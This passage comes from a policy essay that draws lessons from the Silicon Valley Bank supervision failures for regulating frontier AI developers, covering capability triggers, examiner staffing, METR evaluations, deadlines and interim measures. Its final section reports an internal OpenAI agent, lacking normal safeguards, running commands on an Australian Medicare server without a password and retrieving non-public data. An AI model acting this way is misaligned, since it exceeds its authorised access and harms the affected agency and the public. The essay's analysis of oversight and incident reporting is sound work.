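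*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), summarizes METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is in the middle of that range, so the study leaves room for both views. Anthropic decides for itself when it has crossed the threshold. Leaving that decision to the firm can be risky. Silicon Valley Bank's managers, for example, got back under their own interest-rate limit by changing an assumption.

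Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability in a model brings a company under stricter oversight, the company has a reason not to look. A trigger based on spending avoids this problem because a company has to keep accounts anyway. A trigger based on capability would need outside testers, or a duty to run particular tests.

All early triggers produce false alarms. Rapid growth does so among banks, since most fast-growing banks survive. False alarms matter less when there are only ten companies to check, provided that the trigger leads to an examination. They would matter much more if crossing the threshold automatically stopped a release. A high spending threshold would also spare start-ups, which could least afford the paperwork.

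### Teams in place before they are needed

Silicon Valley Bank's dedicated supervisory team was not complete until August 2022, about 20 months after the bank's assets passed $100 billion. Some Federal Reserve officials later suggested sending in large-bank experts before a growing bank reaches the threshold. An AI regulator could go further and assign examiners to every company near the frontier now, so that they already know the staff, computer systems and previous models when something triggers closer oversight.

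Intensifying oversight quickly would take a lot of people. The San Francisco Fed wanted a team of 20 for one bank. Teams of that size for ten AI developers would require 200 people, well above the European Commission's 2025 staff count for its whole AI Office. Teams of five would require only 50, but each would lose a fifth of its knowledge whenever someone left. High turnover weakened the small team that supervised Signature Bank.

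Ball and Ramakrishnan expect technical expertise in government to stay scarce even if money is plentiful, which is one reason they favour covering only the largest developers. METR also has limited capacity and may skip some model releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That page had no estimate for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

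METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, though in theory the roughly 1,000 test runs could finish in about a day. Much of the remaining time goes on arranging secure access to an unreleased model, working out how it behaves, restarting failed runs and checking whether the model cheated. A regulator could do some of this before a new model arrives by agreeing standing access with each developer, keeping its own testing systems ready and practising on older models. This would shorten an evaluation without requiring more scientists.

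AI can also do some of the checking. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor based on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating in every run, and people then confirmed what it flagged. Regulators with a small staff could check more this way, but they would be relying on a product of a company they oversee. They would at least want to check each developer's models with another developer's system.

A permanent team may come to share the company's outlook, as First Republic's examiners did. The risk is greater in AI because so much of the expertise comes from the companies. Jaffe and Sherburn's human experts, for example, had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Moving examiners between companies would help, but the team would lose knowledge with each move. It may be better to keep the team and have a second group, with no ties to the company, repeat a few of the team's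 assessments each year.

### Fresh assessments, with tests that still work

Silicon Valley Bank's new examiners spent about nine months building a case for changing the rating they had inherited. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it presumed a new model was as safe as the last one until someone proved otherwise.

METR began its work on Opus 5.5 by asking whether using the model now would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. An examiner can answer such questions without first explaining why an earlier grade was wrong. The bank's supervisors might have moved faster if they could have marked its liquidity "not yet assessed" when the new team arrived, instead of carrying over a top rating based on very little work.

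Old tests can mislead much as old ratings can. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For the model that scored about 12 hours, Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could have said whether a rule covering every model with a horizon above 20 hours applied to it. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A regulator therefore needs to keep developing harder tests, and to examine more closely any model that exceeds the range of the existing ones.

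Developers can fairly object that they cannot prepare for tests that keep changing. Regulators could respond by publishing a rule that sets a fixed question, such as whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help, and letting examiners change the tests they use to answer it. Developers would then know what they had to show, and officials would still have to explain their results.

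A new assessment also needs some standard that a developer can fail. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them. The first claim seems too sweeping for Europe, where developers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks. It fits California better, where the law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An examiner there could see that a framework is weak but have little to enforce. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners faced a similar problem when their findings relied on guidance.

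### Deadlines and temporary measures

Officials spent more than seven months drafting an agreement with Silicon Valley Bank after deciding that it needed one. No further step followed automatically if they failed to finish. An AI regulator could instead make the next step automatic after a set time, unless a named official takes responsibility for delaying it and records why.

The time limit would have to be short. A measure that doubles every four months grows about 2.8-fold in the 180 days that the OCC allows itself to present an enforcement action, compared with 1.4-fold in 60 days and 1.2-fold in 30. With a limit of one or two months, officials would act on an assessment that still roughly described the company's models.

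A deadline can also do harm if it runs from the date an examiner issues a finding, because cautious officials might put off issuing findings. It would be safer to start it on a date they cannot easily move, such as the first day of an examination.

Thirty days may be too short to prove anything, so officials would need measures that they could use while they were still investigating. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the "compensating controls" that supervisors could have imposed on Silicon Valley Bank might be:

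- a limit on which employees or customers can use a model
- closer monitoring of agents that have internet access
- a ban on running a model without its normal safeguards
- a short delay before wider release.

The first three would let the developer continue most of its work. Officials could start with those and order a model withdrawn only if they fail or the danger is immediate. In June 2026 the Commerce Department began with an order that took two Anthropic models off the market worldwide.

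The main objection to temporary measures is that they give officials arbitrary power. In August 2026 ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". An official who wanted to favour one company could hold up its rival for 30 days at an important moment, then find a reason for another 30. A developer could lose its lead in that time, and its model might be obsolete before a court ruled on the case.

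Legislators could reduce this danger by limiting the number of renewals, requiring written reasons and giving developers a hearing within days. They could also require officials to publish the reasons once the immediate risk had passed, so that outsiders could check whether similar companies were treated alike. Officials would still have some discretion, because nobody can write exact criteria for dangers that have not yet appeared. ARI objects to unstated criteria, but it wants an enforceable federal framework. A mild measure with an expiry date is much easier to justify on incomplete evidence than an order with no stated end.

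### Three months to report a break-in

OpenAI's breach of an Australian health portal shows how much time can pass before any of these procedures could start. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the best account, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

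OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

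| Stage | Dates | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Total | | 92 |

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September, he said that no personal information was believed at that stage to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But Hollingworth reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Albanese told OpenAI's chief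 executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

Reporting deadlines would have shortened only one of the three stages. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that existing deadlines range from 72 hours in New York to limits that vary with severity in California and the EU. If Australia had required developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning about it, the email would have been due on 15 August, counting from 12 August. That is 26 days before it came. Under California's ordinary 15-day limit, it would have been due 14 days before it came. Neither rule would have shortened the first 54 days.

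A deadline that starts on discovery can reward a company for discovering things slowly. To shorten the first stage, a regulator would have to require developers to monitor agents while they work, at least those that can reach outside systems, and to keep logs that others can search. With billions of runs, that monitoring would have to be largely automatic, and it would produce many false alarms. The number of runs also made OpenAI's review difficult, but it is also why a company needs to notice a break-in sooner than seven weeks after it happens.

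Faster reporting has drawbacks. Early reports are often incomplete, and a regulator with few experts could overlook an important one among hundreds of trivial ones. A short first notice, followed by a fuller report a few weeks later, would make reporting easier for developers. Sorting incidents by severity would reduce the burden on officials, although in this case a company could reasonably have been unsure how severe the incident was until it had investigated.

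The government could have saved the last nine days, and the remedy is inexpensive. Officials could give developers one named contact who is always on duty, and require any agency that receives a report about an AI agent to pass it to the AI Safety Institute the same day. Information moved even more slowly inside the Federal Reserve, where surveillance staff flagged Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses about eight months before the Board of Governors heard about them.

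Tests before public release would probably not have covered this agent, because OpenAI was using it internally, but rules that apply to the whole company could have. California's law requires large developers to summarise the risks of their internal use, but normally only every three months, which is about how long this news took to reach the prime minister's office.
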